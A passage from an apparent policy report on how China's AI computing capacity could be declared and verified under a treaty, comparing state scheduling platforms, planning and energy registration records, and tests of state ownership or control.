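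Such terms appeal most to companies with idle machines. Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, doesn't seem to be among them. In 中国证券报's *算力网系统远比想象复杂 关键是要把算力资源用好* (2026), its cloud chief, Tang Daosheng, said the company had long been somewhat short of computing power. Tencent's capital spending grew by only 3 per cent in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, mainly because it could not buy enough GPUs. Tang advised making good use of one's own computing power. A voluntary platform will therefore probably attract spare capacity first and the busiest training clusters last.

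Companies may have less choice about monitoring than about scheduling, because a regulator can more easily demand a report from a company than make it accept other people's computing jobs. MIIT has a separate monitoring system, the China Computing Platform, which was connected to platforms in all 31 mainland provinces by September 2026, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News.

### The NDA's platform

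The NDA's national platform, whose monitoring system is at the Pengcheng Laboratory, is officially still a test platform. It covers the ten clusters and some capacity in regions without a hub. Deng Qing, who directs the laboratory's work on the computing network's "ecosystem", told Wang and Wu that monitoring had to come before scheduling. Data centres use such different chips that an operator must first know where capacity is and how busy it is.

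At the end of March 2026 the platform monitored about 72 per cent of the country's intelligent computing, according to official figures reported by CGTN. The hubs had more than 80 per cent, so some of their capacity must have been unmonitored. The newest figure the NDA has given is 1,450 EFLOPS at FP16, on 28 August, according to 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026).

| Monitored capacity (EFLOPS) | National total used for comparison (EFLOPS) | Share |
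|---|---|---|
| 1,370, March 2026 | 1,882, March 2026 | about 72% (official) |
| 1,450, August 2026 | 2,185, June 2026 (MIIT) | 66% |
| 1,450, August 2026 | 2,450, July 2026 (NDA) | 59% |

The platform's coverage fell on either comparison. Between March and August it added 80 EFLOPS, while the national total, which 高 and 向 reported for July, had grown by almost 570 EFLOPS. State television also reported "over 60 per cent" in early August, according to HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年*.

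New data centres may just need a few months to connect. Even so, as long as data centres were built faster than they were connected, a government that declared only its monitored capacity would mostly leave out its newest machines, which are likely to include many of its fastest chips.

The August announcement gave no new figure for schedulable capacity, but it suggested how the NDA intends to raise it. More than 20 organisations that already schedule computing joined the platform. The national platform might pass a job to one of them, which would pass it on to a data centre. A treaty that used the scheduling test would have to specify whether this indirect connection counts.

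### MIIT's nodes and identifiers

MIIT's interconnection nodes work more like a marketplace. Under the ministry's scheme, a company with computing to offer registers at a node's service centre and receives a unique identifier. It then files with the national node, and its computing goes into the regional library of identifiers. The ministry calls this "entering the network and the market" (入网入市). The company also links its machines to the node through a standard interface.

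A customer submits a request at the service centre, and the node's software looks for suitable computing and a network route to it. Another company, such as a cloud provider or telecom operator with reseller status, can then distribute the work. A listing therefore makes a data centre easier to find, but does not necessarily give the national platform control of any of the machines there.

Under the scheme, MIIT's local communications administrations build the systems for issuing identifiers and monitoring security, while companies build the service centres and the search software. 经济参考报's *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026) reported 17 approved regional nodes.

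The ministry's system is growing quickly from a small base. 中国信通院's *算力互联网体系架构研究报告（2025年）* (2026) reports that it had 136 providers and 117 EFLOPS in December 2025, and puts the number of computing operators in China at more than 7,000. 聯合新聞網 reported that the system's capacity had reached 362 EFLOPS by the end of September 2026. That would be 14 per cent of the country's 2,592 EFLOPS of intelligent computing, or less if the 362 EFLOPS include ordinary servers and supercomputers, which can also have identifiers.

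The number of identifiers can't be used as a count of chips. It rose almost twelvefold in those nine months, from 1.02 million to 11.98 million, while capacity only tripled. At the end there were about 33,000 identifiers per EFLOPS, roughly ten times the number of A100s needed to provide one EFLOPS. Ordinary processors may account for some of the difference. It also arises because MIIT's action plan allows identifiers for virtual machines, containers (packages of software that run separately on a shared machine) and programming interfaces, so one chip can have many identifiers.

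An identifier would be more useful to an inspector if it stayed with one physical chip, because the inspector could then recognise a chip that appeared on two platforms or had moved between sites. 中国信通院 describes an addressing system that goes from the city down to the server and the chip, so the technical basis for this may already exist.

### The Supercomputing Internet

The Ministry of Science and Technology started the National Supercomputing Internet in 2023 to connect the country's supercomputing centres, and it now also offers AI computing. More than 30 major centres had joined by 2025, according to 环球网, and the consortium behind the network had over 200 members.

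Its published record of scheduling is more concrete than the NDA's. In 2024 the platform supplied ten billion core-hours, equivalent to about 1.1 million processor cores running all year. Users typically had work at about three centres at once.

By July 2026 the Supercomputing Internet had more than 3.5 million CPU cores and 250,000 GPU cards, according to Wu (2026). The GPU count is hard to compare with the other figures without the cards' models. If every card were as fast as an A100, they would provide 78 EFLOPS at FP16, or 4 per cent of MIIT's national total for June. If every card were as fast as an H100, they would provide about 250 EFLOPS, or 11 per cent. The real capacity could be below that range, since many of the cards are Chinese and some may be slower than an A100.

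| System | Backed by | Main purpose | Members | Latest capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National test platform | NDA | Monitoring, with some scheduling | 1,129 facilities (end of 2025) | 1,450 EFLOPS monitored (August 2026); 110 schedulable (end of 2025) |
| Interconnection nodes | MIIT | Listing computing for rent | 136 providers (December 2025) | 362 EFLOPS listed (September 2026) |
| Supercomputing Internet | Ministry of Science and Technology | Scheduling outside users' work | More than 30 major centres (2025) | 250,000 GPU cards (July 2026) |

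The capacities in the table can't be added together, because one data centre may belong to all three systems. In its plan, MIIT aims to bring the Supercomputing Internet up to the ministry's standards, which would increase the overlap.

The three big telecom operators also connect other companies' data centres to their trial networks. 中国信通院 reported more than 60 such suppliers and a total of over 60 EFLOPS. The operators are state-owned, so a treaty would have to say whether their networks are "state platforms". Customers may be using little of the connected capacity. The networks had supplied just over 16 million card-hours in total, which 60 EFLOPS of H100s would deliver in 11 days and the same capacity in A100s in less than four. Some customers pay by other units, such as the amount of text a model processes, so the true use is probably higher.

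### What "public computing" covers

MIIT's action plan applies only to "public computing" (公共算力), but it does not define the term. The term seems to include some privately owned computing, because one of the plan's targets for 2026 is to connect the public computing resources of the country's leading computing companies. It probably does not cover everything those companies own, since the word "public" would then be unnecessary.

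MIIT's explanation of the plan, published in the newspaper 中国电子报 in June 2025, suggests a different meaning. The ministry says interconnection lets users find and call on computing from different owners as easily as they use water or electricity. The scheme for the nodes similarly treats a provider as a business that supplies computing to users. The most natural reading is that computing is public if its owner, whoever that is, offers it to outside customers. The computer industry uses "public cloud" in the same sense. Xiamen's instructions also fit this reading, since they require every report to label the type of resource pool "public".

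A company's in-house clusters would then not count as public computing. If Tencent rents out some of its GPUs through its cloud business and trains its own models on others, only the rented ones would count. This is an inference from how MIIT uses the term, and the ministry could adopt a wider meaning, such as one that includes any data centre built with government money.

Companies that sell access to a model instead of a machine are harder to classify. When a customer queries a model through an API, the model runs on the developer's chips, but the customer can't choose the chips or run anything else on them. 中国信通院 includes such services in its description of the "computing internet", and MIIT's identifiers can cover APIs. If this made the chips behind these services public, the definition would include much of a developer's capacity for answering users but not its training clusters.

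This would be a serious gap in a declaration of AI compute, because developers train their most capable models on large clusters that they might not rent to anyone.

### The Zhengzhou node

The Supercomputing Internet's core node in Zhengzhou began trial operation in February 2026 and official operation in July. Its main machine, the Sugon 8000, has about 100,000 Chinese-made accelerator cards in a room of 2,000 square metres. Together, the cards would provide 31 EFLOPS if each were as fast as an A100, or 99 EFLOPS if each were as fast as an H100. The machine's chief designer, Li Bin, told Global Times (2026) that it could handle 5 to 10 per cent of China's current demand for running AI models if it did nothing else.

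All of this should count under the scheduling test, as long as the treaty recognises the Supercomputing Internet as a state platform. This would be less certain if the treaty named only the NDA's platform. That platform monitors some capacity outside the hubs, but official descriptions do not list the locations. Cao Zhiguang, a vice-president of Sugon's Henan subsidiary, has said the node is also connected to the national scheduling system, which suggests it would qualify.

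Using MIIT's nodes as the test would give yet another result. Hubei received central China's only regional interconnection node in August 2026, according to 聯合新聞網. Zhengzhou is in Henan, which is also in central China, so it has a "core node" of one national network but no regional node of the other. Its computing could still get identifiers through a node elsewhere. A treaty that referred only to "national computing nodes" would lead to disputes about which nodes it meant.

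### A site that is only partly connected

Suppose a cloud company has 20,000 H100s in one building, or about 20 EFLOPS. It uses 15,000 for its own models and rents out the other 5,000 through its cloud service, under official identifiers. Of those 5,000, it lets a state platform assign work to 1,000 that would otherwise be idle.

The company's listed capacity is then about 5 EFLOPS and its schedulable capacity about 1. Its monitored capacity could be 5 or 20, depending on whether it reports only the pools it rents out or the whole building. In Xiamen it would probably report 5, because the daily report there has fields for computing the centre has sold and still has for sale, but none for chips it keeps for itself or for the building's total.

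Inspectors who visited the building would see 20,000 cards. If the company had declared 5,000, they could not tell from the cards themselves which ones were connected. The company can move a server between pools by changing its software settings, perhaps just before the inspectors arrive. Counting the whole building if any part of it is connected would remove this problem, but it would also give a company that wanted to keep its training cluster out of the declaration a reason to put its rented machines in a separate building.

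The schedulable part can also change from day to day. A deputy director of the national supercomputing centre in Taiyuan told 环球网 that the centre used the Supercomputing Internet to offer its idle capacity to others. It presumably has less to offer when its own users are busy, even though its machines are the same. A declaration of schedulable capacity would therefore need a rule for when to measure it, or would need to use the maximum over some period.

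Customers also do not need a state platform to combine capacity from several sites. Fang Lei, the founder of a cloud company, told 中国证券报 that model developers can already use fast private lines to combine computing bought from two suppliers. He thought users should do this themselves because they care most about the cost. A developer could therefore assemble a large training cluster from capacity that no state platform schedules.

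### What the platforms can check

Platforms get their data largely from the companies themselves. In Xiamen, the signature on a centre's daily report shows that the centre sent it and that nobody altered it on the way, but the signature would still be valid if the centre had left out 1,000 cards. In Shanghai, applicants are responsible for the truth of their applications. The city's experts review the applications, but the notice does not mention visits to count machines.

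MIIT's system automates more of the reporting. Gateways managed by the national platform collect identifiers from the data centres and information about how the machines are running. When a provider registers, the platform is supposed to check that the information is true, complete and not a duplicate. "Complete" refers to the details of the computing the provider has registered, so a provider could pass the check by fully describing one cluster while keeping a second cluster in the same building off the system.

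A centre that pushes its own data to a platform can also disconnect easily, by no longer sending it. The platform's operator would notice that the data had stopped but wouldn't know whether the machines had been shut down, moved or given other work. Access to the platform's records would help foreign inspectors a great deal with data centres that do connect, because they could compare the list of cards with the cards on site. They would need evidence from outside the platform, such as the site's electricity supply or construction paperwork, to find a cluster that had never connected.

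## Registered with planning and industry authorities

A data centre that never connects to a platform still needs a site, a power supply and, above a certain size, permission to use the energy. Chinese authorities record each of these steps, so a registration test can include the in-house training clusters that the scheduling test misses. But China has no single register of data centres, and the records differ a good deal in which facilities they cover and what they contain.

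### From proposal to operation

The first record is the project filing (备案). A State Council regulation in force since 2017, *企业投资项目核准和备案管理条例*, requires a company to notify the local investment authority before it starts building. The company provides its name, the project's name, location, size, content and total investment, and a statement that the project complies with industrial policy. The authority records the project without judging its merits. Projects on a government list need approval (核准), but private data centres normally need only a filing.

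The next is the energy-conservation review. Under the NDRC's 2023 rules, a project had to pass it before construction if it would use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. The rules also set a threshold in tonnes of coal, but a building that runs on electricity reaches the electricity threshold first. The company submits a report on its expected consumption, equipment and efficiency, and a local or provincial authority decides. According to 中国信息通信研究院's *中国绿色算力发展研究报告（2024年）* (2024), China's 8.1 million standard racks used 150 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023, or about 18,500 each. At that average, a project with about 270 standard racks would reach the threshold.

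A company that rents out server space or computing also needs a telecom licence. MIIT issues it to companies that operate in several provinces, and the provincial communications administration issues it to the rest. The licence covers the company and its type of service and doesn't record how many chips the company has. A company that uses all its machines itself does not need one. MIIT's rules for interconnection nodes require operators to hold a licence but exempt public institutions, 經濟通 reported in February 2026.

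Once a data centre is running, its operator may also have to answer energy inspectors and fill in survey returns.

| Record | Authority | Trigger | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project filing | Local investment authority | A plan to build | Location, size, investment |
| Energy review | Local or provincial authority, under NDRC rules | 5 million kWh a year | Expected energy use, equipment |
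| Telecom licence | MIIT or provincial communications administration | Selling hosting or computing | Company, type of service |
| Energy inspection | MIIT and local industry authorities | Large size or heavy electricity use | Metered electricity, racks, server types |
| Survey return | MIIT, once jointly with the NDRC and NDA | More than 100 standard racks in MIIT's survey | Capacity and, in the joint survey, chip numbers |

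### What energy inspectors see

Energy inspectors mainly want to know how much of a data centre's electricity reaches its computers and how much goes to cooling and other overheads. To find out, they collect a great deal that would interest a foreign inspector. MIIT's *数据中心能效专项监察工作手册* (2024), a manual for these inspections, sets out the procedure:

1. The company writes a separate report on each of its data centres, with the address, a floor plan, and the substations and transformers that supply it.
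2. It states the number of racks and servers, the shares of CPU and GPU servers, and what they do. The manual's examples include AI training and AI inference (running finished models).
3. It ticks a box for its business model, one of which is "own use", and another for its type of ownership.
4. It reports the electricity used each month by the whole site and by the computing equipment alone.
5. An inspection agency checks the report for gaps and contradictions, then visits the site to compare it with the meters, accounts and bills.

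The inspectors therefore verify electricity but not chips. The form has no field for chip models, and the manual includes no instruction to open servers. Meter readings can still reveal unreported machines. If a company reported 100 GPU servers of 10 kW each, they could use at most 8.8 million kilowatt-hours a year. If the meters for computing equipment showed 40 million, the company would have to explain what else was running.

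The manual covers data centres with at least 3,000 standard racks, which Chinese planners class as large, and smaller ones that the authorities manage as major energy users. It suggests a minimum of 10 million kilowatt-hours a year for the smaller ones, equivalent to about 540 racks at the average electricity use per rack in 2023. According to 中国电子报 (2026), a newspaper that MIIT supervises, the ministry's plan for 2026 added computing facilities to the industries in which local authorities should, in principle, inspect every company over 2026 and 2027.

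Shanghai sets a lower threshold of 800 standard racks and publishes the names of the facilities that meet it. In August 2026 上海市经济信息化委 (2026), the city's economy and informatization commission, listed 94 such facilities and, separately, 17 computing facilities due for a fuller inspection. Among them are two buildings at an AI computing centre run by the AI company SenseTime, four at Tencent's AI computing centre for the Yangtze River Delta, and two of Alibaba's at Fengjing. Tencent must accept an inspection even if it stays off a scheduling platform.

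The lists give the operator and the building but no capacity. They would still let a foreign government check whether China had left a known Shanghai site out of a declaration. The commission also forbids companies from concealing or falsifying data. It visits only some of the sites, which it chooses after reading the reports.

### The 100-rack survey

MIIT's yearly survey covers much smaller facilities. For the 2023 survey, 上海市经济信息化委 (2024) asked companies about every data centre above 100 standard racks. The survey used four forms, one each for centres in use, under construction, planned for the five-year period to 2025, and at the "edge" (small sites close to users). Companies sent the forms by email and a stamped copy by post.

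The 2024 survey replaced the forms with an online register. 上海市经济信息化委 (2025) told companies to enter each computing centre above 100 standard racks in the registration system of MIIT's China Computing Platform and to update the centre's details. The notice is dated 6 January 2025 and the deadline was 13 January. With only a week to reply, companies probably copied figures they already had rather than recounting their equipment.

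At 2.5 kW each, 100 standard racks have a power of 250 kW. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kW, so the threshold in chips is:

250 kW ÷ 10 kW = 25 servers, and 25 × 8 = 200 H100s, or about 0.2 EFLOPS at FP16.

Chinese hardware provides less compute for the same power. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910C chips and provides about 0.3 EFLOPS. Outside analysts estimate that it draws about 560 kW, so a single system would be well above the threshold. At 250 kW, the same chips would provide about 0.13 EFLOPS.

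A room with 200 H100s can't train a frontier model in a useful time. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 200 H100s would need about four years to perform that many. The size limit for rooms would matter more if a state or company used many small ones. About 110 rooms just under the limit would hold 22 EFLOPS, or 1 per cent of MIIT's national total for June 2026.

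A threshold in kilowatts also misses more compute as chips improve. At 250 kW, a room of A100s could have had about 0.1 EFLOPS, half as much as a room of H100s. Negotiators who borrowed the Chinese threshold for a treaty would have to lower it every few years or express it in EFLOPS or chips.

### The joint survey of March 2025

Three months later, the NDRC, MIIT and NDA, which otherwise publish separate figures, ran a joint survey. Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatization (上海市经济信息化委) sent its version to telecom operators, infrastructure companies, cloud companies and others on 17 April 2025. Recipients had to describe their facilities as of midnight at the end of 31 March and reply by 22 April, both on stamped paper and on a USB stick.

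The survey covered facilities that were built, under construction or planned. Companies had to report their investment, capacity, occupancy, standard racks, design efficiency and share of green power. They also had to report the number of chips and the share made in China. In the spring of 2025, the Chinese government was at least asking for the figures a foreign inspector would want most.

The body of the notice sets no minimum size, but it limits the survey to general and intelligent computing, which leaves out the third official category, supercomputing. Some supercomputing centres now have large numbers of AI chips. A centre that classified a machine containing these chips as a supercomputer could perhaps leave it out of the survey without breaking the rules.

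The commission held companies responsible for their figures and did not normally let them change them afterwards. It promised to trace errors to whoever had made them. It also banned companies from leaking or selling survey data to any organisation or person. So a company in Shanghai could not give its return to a foreign inspector. The Chinese government would have to release the data itself or lift the ban.

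The survey may also explain the puzzling figure of 215.5 EFLOPS for the eight hubs, which has the same reference date as the survey and was published a few weeks after Shanghai's returns were due. If the count used early returns, it would have left out operators who had not yet answered, while MIIT's national figure of 748 EFLOPS for the same date could have come from its own, fuller register. No official has confirmed this explanation.

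### Automated monitoring

Survey data goes out of date quickly. By MIIT's totals, even a complete survey in June 2025 would have covered only 36 per cent of the capacity that existed a year later.

In January 2026 MIIT's general office issued a notice on automated monitoring, *关于全面开展算力态势感知自动化监测工作的通知*. According to the summary in 中国电子报 (2026), the ministry wants "one ledger" (一本账) of the country's computing resources. By the end of 2026, the China Computing Platform is to collect data automatically from all 31 mainland provinces and from "key computing companies". They were to join in two batches after an earlier pilot. MIIT also wants a mechanism for checking the quality of the data, according to a state television report carried by 环球网.

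Neither account names the key companies or explains how MIIT chooses them. If "key companies" covers only telecom operators and cloud providers, a large AI developer with its own data centres might have to report only through its province. If it covers the leading developers, MIIT would get company-wide figures, which would help it notice machines that a local authority had missed.

The provinces joined the network ahead of the 2028 target. *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025) reported that ten provincial platforms were connected in August 2025, with plans to connect 20 by the end of the year and all 31 by 2028. In April 2026, MIIT vice-minister Zhang Yunming still described full coverage as a future task, according to 經濟通. By September, all 31 had joined, and Xinhua quoted He Baohong, chief engineer of the China Academy of Information and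 Communications Technology, as saying that the system made it possible to determine how much computing the country has.

Xinhua's report did not mention the key companies, so it confirms only part of the goal for 2026. It also concerns links between platforms, and a provincial platform can be connected to the national one while many data centres in the province are not yet connected to either. MIIT evidently sees more to do, since its five-year plan for the communications industry calls for deeper automated monitoring, as 每经网 reported. The State Council asked for stronger monitoring and scheduling in the same month, according to 经济参考报.

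The platform is also a marketplace for computing, and some of its published numbers can be mistaken for a count of registered data centres. *China builds platform to hone AI edge* (Ma, 2025) reports that a Beijing healthcare company ran an AI task on machines in Ningxia for 10,000 yuan, when buying and maintaining servers would typically have cost over 2 million. The "more than 10,000 registered companies" in official reports are users of this marketplace, which had just over 200 suppliers in September 2026, according to 聯合新聞網. The September announcements did not give the number of data centres in the register.

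### Whether the records already amount to a declaration

Chinese companies arguably already make something like a declaration to their own government, so officials would have records to build on if Beijing agreed to declare its AI compute. The surveys and inspections cover private and state-owned companies, machines that companies use themselves and those they rent out, and provinces with and without a hub. The register covers sites down to 250 kW. Companies have reported chip numbers at least once, and they report planned sites before any chips arrive. For a large site, officials can compare the filing, the energy review, the meter readings and the survey return.

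Companies also have less choice about these records than about joining Shanghai's scheduling platform. The city based its 2025 energy inspections on the national Energy Conservation Law, as 上海市经济信息化委 stated in that year's notice. The surveys rest on ministerial notices, a weaker legal basis. This is a drawback for a declaration because the joint survey asked about chips, while the inspections don't count them.

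The main objection is that the companies supply nearly all the figures themselves. Local officials may check the returns and ask questions, but neither the survey notices nor the inspection manual provides for anyone to count chips. Automation doesn't fully solve this if the data centre's own software compiles the report, as it does in Xiamen.

Some companies and local governments also have reasons to misreport. Under the July 2024 plan for greener data centres, cities should not, in principle, plan new large data centres if their existing ones are less than half occupied, so a city that wants another has a motive to overstate occupancy. A company with Nvidia chips that the United States bans from sale to China has a motive to omit them from a survey that asks about chip origin, in case the data leaks. The ban on leaks may be partly meant to reassure such companies.

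The penalties at the filing stage are small. Under the 2017 regulation, a company that fails to file, or files false information, first gets a deadline to correct the problem. If it misses the deadline, the fine is between 20,000 and 50,000 yuan, much less than the price of one H100.

Xinhua's September 2026 report listed an unclear count of resources and slow monitoring among the industry's problems in recent years. MIIT's need for "one ledger" suggests that its earlier surveys had not produced one. The records are good material for a declaration, but someone would have to merge them, remove duplicates and check the chips before another government could rely on the result.

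### Defence and classified facilities

Companies in China file ordinary investment projects through a national online system, but the 2017 regulation exempts projects involving state secrets from using it. The regulation also lets the defence-industry regulator write separate rules for investment by defence-industry companies. The NDRC's 2023 energy rules exempted projects involving state secrets from energy review altogether. A classified AI data centre could therefore be legal and still be missing from the two civilian records that come before construction.

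The Shanghai survey notices contain no exemption for defence. They may not need one, because they are addressed to companies, and a data centre that belongs to the armed forces isn't a company. Chinese surveys do sometimes cover sensitive institutions. For a 2024 survey of data resources (not computing), the Chongqing Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (重庆市经济和信息化委员会) told national laboratories to use a separate form. The authorities could handle classified computing in a similar way, with a separate return that goes to fewer people. The state would then know about the machines, but they might never appear in MIIT's totals.

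Some outside experts suspect that China has a large hidden pool of computing, according to 陳 in *南華早報：中國工信部公布最新智能算力數字驚人！高出預估6000多倍*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. They cite the official figure of 1,882 EFLOPS for March 2026, which was more than 6,000 times the Chinese capacity on the TOP500, a public ranking of supercomputers. This is weak evidence for secret sites because the ranking is voluntary, most commercial AI clusters never enter it, and it measures speed at 64-bit precision, at which an H100 is about fifteen times slower than at FP16. The officials who compiled the total also know about the capacity it includes.

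In the same article, Jack Dongarra, a Turing Award winner who helps compile the ranking, said that China had stopped submitting details of its most advanced machines because of geopolitical tension. His statement doesn't show how many of these machines are military, or how many are also missing from the civilian registers. A declaration based on the registers would need a rule for military or unregistered sites, because otherwise a state could remove a data centre from the list by classifying it.

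### A server room below the threshold

Suppose a drug company has 160 H100s in its office basement. They fill 20 servers and draw about 200 kW, equivalent to 80 standard racks. The company uses them only for its own research.

The room has fewer than 100 standard racks, so MIIT's yearly survey doesn't cover it. Even at full power all year, the servers would use about 1.75 million kilowatt-hours, so with ordinary cooling the room stays below the threshold for an energy review and far below those for an inspection. The company doesn't sell computing, so it needs no telecom licence. If it put the servers in an existing room without any construction, it may not have made a project filing either. The body of the Shanghai notice for the joint survey set no minimum size, but a drug company might not have realised that a survey for telecom and cloud companies applied to it.

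Under a registration test, the room is therefore outside the network, or at best included by accident. One such room has only 0.16 EFLOPS. If the company had ten of them in different cities, it would have 1,600 chips, enough to fill an 800-rack site that Shanghai lists by name. MIIT's survey applies its threshold to each computing centre, so the ten rooms would not be counted together to reach it. A treaty could close this gap by applying the threshold to everything a company owns, but it would then need rules on subsidiaries.

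Two such rooms in the same building have 160 standard racks together, which passes the threshold only if the rooms count as one centre. The Shanghai notice does not explain how to decide this. A shared power supply would be a reasonable criterion, because an inspector can see it and a company can't change it by renaming a room.

### A project filed but never built

A registration test can also include too much. Companies file a project's location, size and budget with the authorities before construction, so a test based on registration alone would count data centres that do not yet exist.

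Companies also tend to announce more than they build at first. 经济参考报 reported that a data centre project in Langfang, near Beijing, was expected to receive 26.2 billion yuan in total investment, including 3 billion for the first phase. Construction is under way. If compute rises in line with spending, a declaration based on the full plan could list almost nine times the capacity that the first phase would provide.

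Chinese authorities remove filings for inactive projects, but slowly. Under NDRC measures from 2017, a company that has neither begun construction nor taken any other official step within two years of filing must either explain that it still intends to build or withdraw the filing. If it does neither and ignores a reminder, the authority removes the filing from public view and the certificate lapses. A company can apparently keep its filing valid for longer by continuing to submit explanations.

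The joint survey handled this better than a filing does, because it separated built, unfinished and planned facilities. A declaration could do the same, counting only installed chips towards the total and listing the other sites at zero. Inspectors would still want the planned sites listed so that they knew where to look a year later. If a site was still declared at zero but its substation had begun to draw 100 megawatts, they would have a clear reason to visit it.

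## Owned or controlled by the state

The form for MIIT's energy inspections has a box for a data centre's type of ownership. One answer is enough if a single company owns the building, buys the chips and uses them. But many large sites involve several companies, some state-owned and some private, so "state-owned" could refer to the company that owns the building, the one that buys the chips or the one that uses them.

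### Land, building, chips and user

Under China's constitution, the state owns all urban land and rural collectives own most of the rest, while companies hold only rights to use it. A test based on land ownership would therefore count every data centre in a Chinese city as state-owned, even if Apple owned the servers inside.

The other layers vary more. Suppose a state telecom operator has a building in Hohhot where a private AI developer trains its models on 10,000 H100s, or about 10 EFLOPS. The developer could bring its own servers and pay for space, power and cooling (hosting). It could rent servers that the operator has bought (a lease). Or the operator could rent servers from a private leasing company and then rent them to the developer (a sublease).

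| | Hosting | Lease | Sublease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the building | State operator | State operator | State operator |
| Owner of the chips | AI developer | State operator | Leasing company |
| Company that maintains the servers | AI developer | State operator | State operator |
| User | AI developer | AI developer | AI developer |

A declaration of all chips in state-owned buildings would include the 10 EFLOPS under any of these contracts. A declaration of state-owned chips would include them only under the lease, and a declaration of compute that state bodies use would never include them. Public money can also pay for privately owned chips, for example if the developer bought its servers with a loan from a state bank.

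Inspectors would see the same 10,000 cards each time and would need the contracts to tell the cases apart. Contracts are also easy to change. A state company could sell its chips to a private one and lease them back the same day, and the chips would drop off a list of state-owned compute without being moved.

Owners can be hard to identify from outside, as with a large campus in Ulanqab. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), an entry in a research organisation's database of AI data centres, puts the campus's capacity at the equivalent of 123,000 H100s, or about 120 EFLOPS at FP16. The data-centre company VNET is developing the site and announced it at a signing ceremony with the city government and Shandong Hi-Speed Holdings, which is under a provincial state-owned group and bought a large stake in VNET in 2023. Epoch AI thinks ByteDance may own and use the chips, which it estimates are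 Huawei's Ascend 910C, but labels both roles "speculative".

According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), the database named VNET as the chip owner until 30 October 2026. The correction didn't change the estimated number of chips, but it could matter a great deal under an ownership test, because VNET has had a large state shareholder and ByteDance is mostly privately owned.

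### Shares, votes and other kinds of control

Even if everyone agrees on which company owns the chips, that company may have both state and private shareholders. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a report by a commercial data firm, traced the shareholders of five leading Chinese AI developers. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has 13 direct shareholders in its Beijing company, and none is a government body. But some are funds and partnerships, and among their investors WireScreen found 18 government bodies, from the national pension fund to district offices, with a combined stake of 18.1 per cent.

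These "look-through" percentages measure a share of the economic interest, and they can understate control. Suppose a city government owns 60 per cent of an investment company, which owns 60 per cent of a data-centre company. The city's economic interest in the data centre is:

0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, or 36 per cent.

A treaty that counted only companies with more than 50 per cent state ownership on a look-through basis would leave out the data-centre company. But the city would normally control both the investment company and the data-centre company, because it can outvote the other owners of the first, which can outvote the other owners of the second.

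Voting power can also differ from share ownership. The founder of MiniMax, another of the five developers, controlled 72.1 per cent of the votes when the company listed in January 2026, although his vehicles held only 22.7 per cent of the shares after a placement in July. The state owns 0.28 per cent of DeepSeek's Chinese company through a national AI fund. Under the reported terms of DeepSeek's June 2026 funding round, the fund's stake is the only outside stake with a vote, but the founder holds 81.6 per cent and keeps control.

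However, a small stake can come with special rights. In 2021 a company backed by state bodies, including the internet regulator, took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats. One director in three can't direct the company alone, but can learn a lot about it and put the government's view to the others.

The state has ways to influence data centres without owning any shares:

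- Local governments can attach conditions to subsidies. They have most leverage before they pay.
- A state customer that rents a whole data centre for five years can decide what its machines do during that time, much as an owner could.
- Regulators can decide which chips a company may buy. Egypt Independent cites a Reuters report that Beijing gave DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent conditional approval to buy a certain number of Nvidia's H200 chips.
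- The 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and the 2010 National Defence Mobilisation Law provides for the requisition of civilian property.

Only the state customer directs the machines day to day. Permission to buy chips affects how many a company has, but not which models it trains on them. The two laws are broad, and in a crisis they may give the Chinese government control of every data centre in the country. If emergency powers like these counted as control, as some would argue, the word "controlled" would hardly narrow a declaration, because other governments have them too. Under the Defense Production Act, for example, the US president can make companies put government orders first. Treaties usually pair control with jurisdiction, which covers private companies without anyone having to settle who directs them.

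A test of state control would exclude something only if it required a more specific power, such as appointing a company's management or choosing the jobs its machines run. Inspectors would then need to see shareholder agreements and customer contracts, which companies rarely publish.

### The main owners

China Mobile, the largest of the three state telecom operators, publishes the clearest capacity figure. According to its *2026 Interim Results* (2026), it had 112.7 EFLOPS of intelligent computing at FP16 by mid-2026, about 5 per cent of MIIT's national total for June. That was 22 per cent more than the 92.5 EFLOPS it reported for the end of 2025, while the official national total grew by 37 per cent over the same six months.

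China Mobile's figure of 112.7 EFLOPS includes both capacity the company has built and capacity it rents, according to a footnote, which doesn't give the split. Some of the chips therefore belong to other companies, which may count them as well. The figure probably leaves out servers that customers own and keep in China Mobile's buildings. That business seems to be growing fast, since the company's revenue from AI data centres rose by 486 per cent in a year.

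The other two operators, China Telecom and China Unicom, are smaller than China Mobile. China Mobile had revenue of 538 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, while China Telecom had 260.5 billion, according to its *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026), and China Unicom had 201.4 billion. Revenue is a poor guide to computing capacity, but if each of the two had as much capacity as China Mobile, the three together would have about 340 EFLOPS, or 15 per cent of the national total.

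Their capital spending is hard to compare because it also pays for phone networks. Yicai Global's *China Mobile's First-Half Profit Falls 6.3%* reported that China Mobile invested 61 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. China Unicom (2026) reported investing 24.1 billion yuan, 37 per cent of it (about 8.9 billion) in computing. Its computing investment had risen by more than 80 per cent in a year.

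Private companies spend on a similar or larger scale. Tencent's capital spending was 31.9 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, according to 中国证券报, more than China Unicom's in six months. The smaller cloud company 九章云极 plans to build 100 EFLOPS, nearly as much as China Mobile has. Epoch AI's estimate for the VNET campus is already higher than China Mobile's figure for the whole company. Epoch AI also estimates that two Huawei campuses, in Horinger and Wuhu, have the equivalent of 134,000 H100s, or about 130 EFLOPS at FP16. These estimates rely heavily on cooling equipment in satellite images and on assumptions about the chips, so they could be very inaccurate. In early November Epoch AI cut its figure for Wuhu from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000 after changing its estimate of the chip mix.

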